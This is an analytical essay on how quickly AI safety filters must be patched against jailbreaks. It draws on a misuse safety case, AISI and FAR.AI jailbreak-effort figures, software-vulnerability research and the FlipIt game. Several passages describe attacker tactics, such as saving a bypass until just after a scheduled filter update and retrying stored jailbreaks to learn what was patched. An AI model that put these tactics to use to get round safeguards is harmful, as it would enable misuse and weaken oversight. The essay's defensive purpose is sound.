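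A more important assumption is that the operator notices each bypass. Suppose noticing takes 20 days and writing the patch takes another 10, so attackers have a working bypass half the time. Cutting the patching time to one day reduces this only to 41%, while cutting the noticing time to two days reduces it to 29%. If the operator never notices one bypass in ten, attackers will find one of these after about ten months on average, even with one-day patches, and it will stay open until an unrelated update happens to close it.

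Patches can also fail or open new gaps. If half of all one-day patches leave a working bypass and each new try takes another day, the filter is open 6% of the time. That is much better than 25%, so hurried patches can work better than careful ones if somebody checks whether they worked. But the calculation leaves out harmless items that a bad patch blocks, and crashes like the one CrowdStrike caused.

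In the long run, the number of gaps matters most. Suppose a filter has ten gaps, and attackers need 300 days on average to find each one. Because they search for all ten at once, they find the first after about 30 days. Once the operator has closed five, the next takes about 60 days, and the last takes 300. If each patch takes ten days, attackers have a usable gap 25% of the time at first, 14% when five gaps remain, and 3% when one remains. After about 2.7 years, all ten are closed. If the supply of gaps is endless, the share stays at 25% however many the operator closes.

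### When one success is enough

Open time is a reasonable measure for spam, where doubling it usually about doubles the harm, but it can be badly misleading when a single success is catastrophic.

Suppose that whoever finds a bypass has a 1% chance of immediately using it to cause a catastrophe. If the operator takes ten days to patch each bypass, attackers find about nine a year, and the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 9%. If patching takes one day, attackers return to searching sooner and find about 12 a year, so the chance is about 11%. Faster patching doesn't lower this risk, even though the filter is open for an eighth as much time. The operator can reduce the risk by making bypasses harder to find or by paying people to report them.

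The opposite can happen when the harm takes a long time to carry out. If an attacker needs 14 days of uninterrupted access, a filter that closes each bypass within ten days prevents them from finishing with a single bypass, even though the filter can be bypassed a quarter of the time.

The important quantity in both cases is the probability that an attacker finds a bypass and uses it enough to achieve their goal before it is patched. Estimating this probability requires knowing what attackers want to do and how long it takes them.

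### A safety case that depends on response time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make such an estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice, someone with little expertise and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

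Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how much time they spend evading the safeguards. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose when the developer closes their accounts. The results go into a formula for the expected harm per year:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

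Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p(t)* is the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f(t)* describes how many days people are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by making the same progress take longer.

For example, someone who needs 60 answers and can use three a day would finish in 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 40 days, they need 60 days in total. If half of those who try would persist for 20 days but only 5% would persist for 60 days, the safeguards cut the number who get all the answers by 90%.

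The developer in the example retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays for reports, and buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them. It also promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month. If patching fails, it can restrict access to the model, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5.

To test whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still had weeks or months of work to do, so a one-month response was fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure illustrates the method and isn't a forecast.

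The argument also assumes that attackers gain little from asking more than a few questions a day. That seems doubtful if they expect a patch tomorrow, because they could ask everything they can think of today and keep the answers. A novice, though, may not know what to ask until the work has begun. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the developer probably couldn't respond in time to threats that need only a few requests or develop very quickly, and leave those threats as an open problem.

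### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The first calculation assumed that attackers need 30 days to find each bypass, but testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) need hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes a 40-fold difference in effort and notes that the improvement applies only to certain kinds of malicious request.

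The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in the spring of 2026, which is no higher than the earlier figure. The tests covered different models and perhaps different subjects, so this doesn't prove that progress has stopped.

If one expert searched around the clock and shared every jailbreak, and each jailbreak took seven hours to find and a day to patch, the filter would be open 77% of the time. To get back to 3%, the operator would have to patch each one within 14 minutes. Most attackers are less skilled than AISI's testers, and a company can close attackers' accounts. But many attackers can search at once, and they may share what they find.

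Daily patches can still be worthwhile when the attacker needs access over a long period. An attacker who needs the model on 14 separate days spends seven hours in total beating a static filter, but 98 hours if each day's patch forces a new seven-hour search. The benefit is smaller if a patch leaves similar jailbreaks open, because later searches will be shorter.

Money is another way to measure the effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That is a good result, but the novice in the safety case might have twice as much to spend, so the test doesn't rule out that the novice could afford one.

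### Whether old software runs out of flaws

Nobody seems to have tracked a language model's filter for long enough to learn whether its gaps eventually run out. Researchers have studied this question in ordinary software, where the gaps are vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can exploit.

The usual reason for finding and patching vulnerabilities is that it leaves fewer for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate is constant, patching would do little to reduce the number of vulnerabilities left to find.

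In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They chose a version from May 1998 as a baseline and collected the vulnerabilities reported over the next seven and a half years. They then searched old versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the baseline. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the study and 28 in the second.

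The estimated rate of reports fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42. But the improvement was slow, because people took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws.

The study's main weakness is that reports may have fallen because fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people had searched, for how long or how skilfully. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people contributing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes partly measures how much work people are doing.

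OpenBSD may also be unusual. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant overall rise or fall in security bugs across many projects, although some projects got much better or much worse.

The OpenBSD result has held up, however. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time in both. Part of the fall is probably an illusion, because people haven't yet had time to find the flaws in recent versions. New code didn't become reliably safer, so the improvement seems to have come from repairing old code rather than writing better code.

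This evidence supports stable software only if people keep repairing it. A filter that nobody repairs has the same gaps after seven years as on the first day, and attackers know more of them.

### New code and the time attackers need to learn it

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular programs. They compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. They found that new software was not at its most vulnerable just after release, as it would be if people always found the easiest flaws first.

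In 431 releases (62%), the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. If people had found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, the first wait would have been longer only about half the time. Clark and colleagues call the first wait the honeymoon and think it reflects the time attackers need to learn a new system. The first discovery may speed up the second by suggesting a similar flaw, providing tools or attracting other attackers.

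Another possible explanation is that new software has few users, so attackers may have little reason to study it yet. The 700 releases also aren't independent tests, because successive versions of a program share much of their code.

The honeymoon effect depends on nobody already knowing a flaw. When Clark and colleagues included vulnerabilities that people had reported in earlier versions, the median wait fell from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio fell to 1.0, so the typical release no longer had a honeymoon. An operator who replaces a filter but leaves a known bypass open shouldn't expect a honeymoon either.

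Among the first vulnerabilities found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions, which means they were in reused code. These flaws had gone unnoticed for at least one whole version, so they weren't especially easy to find. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first vulnerability was in new code.

Some of the same researchers made a better comparison using Firefox. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version of the browser every six weeks. It later offered organisations a slower edition, which received almost nothing but security fixes for about a year. *Moving Targets* (2014), by Clark, Collis and colleagues, compared the two editions over the same period. Each rapid release added 290,000 lines of code on average, while each update to the slow edition added about 4,700.

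| | Rapid releases | Slow edition |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 465 | 420 |
| Of these, shared with the other edition | 420 | 420 |
| Found only in this edition | 45 | 0 |

About 90% of the vulnerabilities in the rapid releases were in older code that both editions contained. Of the other 45, only five came from a version's new code and became public while that version was current. Clark and colleagues conclude that frequent change may protect software by forcing attackers to keep relearning it.

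The comparison is good evidence that rapid change did little harm, but it doesn't show that rapid change made Firefox safer. A version was current for only six weeks, while half of the Firefox vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied went unpatched for more than 308 days. Most flaws in new code would therefore outlast the version that introduced them, even if attackers needed no time to learn that code. The slow edition also had slightly fewer vulnerabilities.

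These findings don't really conflict with the OpenBSD study. The honeymoon concerns the first few months of a release, while the OpenBSD decline took years of repairs to the same code. Attackers might find few flaws in a program at first, more once they understood it, and fewer again as the flaws ran out. Shi and colleagues say their results don't contradict the 2014 study, because they compared Firefox with OpenBSD rather than rapid releases with slow ones.

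Changing a filter seems most useful when it makes what attackers have learned obsolete. Adding new rules leaves the old gaps in place, much as new Firefox code left the old flaws. Replacing the filter makes more of the attackers' knowledge obsolete, but it also discards years of repairs, so gaps that the operator had closed may return.

Attackers may also learn new systems faster now. The 110-day figure comes from software released before 2008, when people searched for the flaws. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Breaking into a network differs from finding flaws in a new program, but if AI speeds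 up both, an operator can't count on months of safety after a release.

### A game about regaining control

An operator who can't tell whether attackers have found a way in may still want to change something from time to time. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies when to do this, using a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can make a move to take control at any moment. Neither sees the other's moves as they happen, so the defender may have lost control without knowing it. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus a fixed penalty per move, averaged over time.

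Suppose the defender changes a password every ten days, and the attacker steals it every ten days without knowing the defender's schedule. On average, each has control half the time. But if the attacker learns when the last change happened, the regular schedule lets them steal the password just after each change and keep control for almost the whole ten days.

The defender can prevent this by choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution. The chance of a change in the next hour is then the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing when it happened doesn't help the attacker. If changes average one every ten days, an attacker who steals the password every ten days has control 63% of the time. That is much better for the defender than almost 100%, but worse than the 50% from a regular schedule that the attacker doesn't know. In experiments, van Dijk and colleagues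 found that a fixed wait followed by a random one did better than purely random intervals.

Frequent moves by the defender can also make the attacker give up. If stealing a password costs $1,000 and controlling the account is worth $100 a day, the attacker needs ten days to break even. Changing the password every five days makes the theft unprofitable, even if the attacker steals each new password immediately. This makes sense only if the defender's moves are cheap.

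The game fits passwords and keys better than filters, because each move by the defender restores full control and forces the attacker to spend effort again to regain it. A filter update may leave the attacker's bypass working. If the update does block the bypass, the lesson about schedules still applies. An attacker who knows that a company retrains its filter every Monday can save a new bypass until Monday evening and use it for almost a week. If the updates came at random intervals averaging a week, a seven-day campaign would have only a 37% chance of finishing before the next one. Random timing shouldn't delay an urgent patch, since the operator already knows that the filter can be bypassed.

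### What a patch reveals

As with Llama Guard, attackers can compare the old and new versions of any program to see what a patch fixed. Users who don't install the patch may then be in more danger than before its release, particularly if no attacker had known about the flaw.

Suppose a million people use a program and 90% install a patch within a day. The other 100,000 still have the flaw, and attackers can now study the patch to find it. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, releasing the patch was clearly right. If nobody else had found it, the benefit depends on how soon the remaining users update and how likely attackers were to find it anyway, and the developer rarely knows either.

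A fix to one of Firefox's two editions could reveal the same flaw in the other, so Mozilla timed the slower edition's security updates to coincide with the rapid edition's releases. It also delayed publishing details of recent vulnerabilities, although anyone could still read the changed code.

A developer can reduce the danger by having a patch ready before the flaw becomes public. Shi and colleagues found that Firefox almost always had one ready. *Rapidly Leveling up Firefox Security* describes how Mozilla took less than 21 hours to fix a flaw from a hacking contest. But a patch protects only the people whose browsers receive it, and Shi and colleagues had no data on when users installed the patches.

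A filter on a company's own server doesn't depend on users to install updates, and attackers can't compare its code before and after a change. They can still compare its verdicts by saving a collection of working jailbreaks and retrying them after each update. The jailbreaks that now fail show what the company has noticed, and attackers can keep the rest for later because the company probably doesn't know about them. The company can make this harder by watching for accounts that send many old jailbreaks at once, and the prompts that still get through would show it what to patch next.
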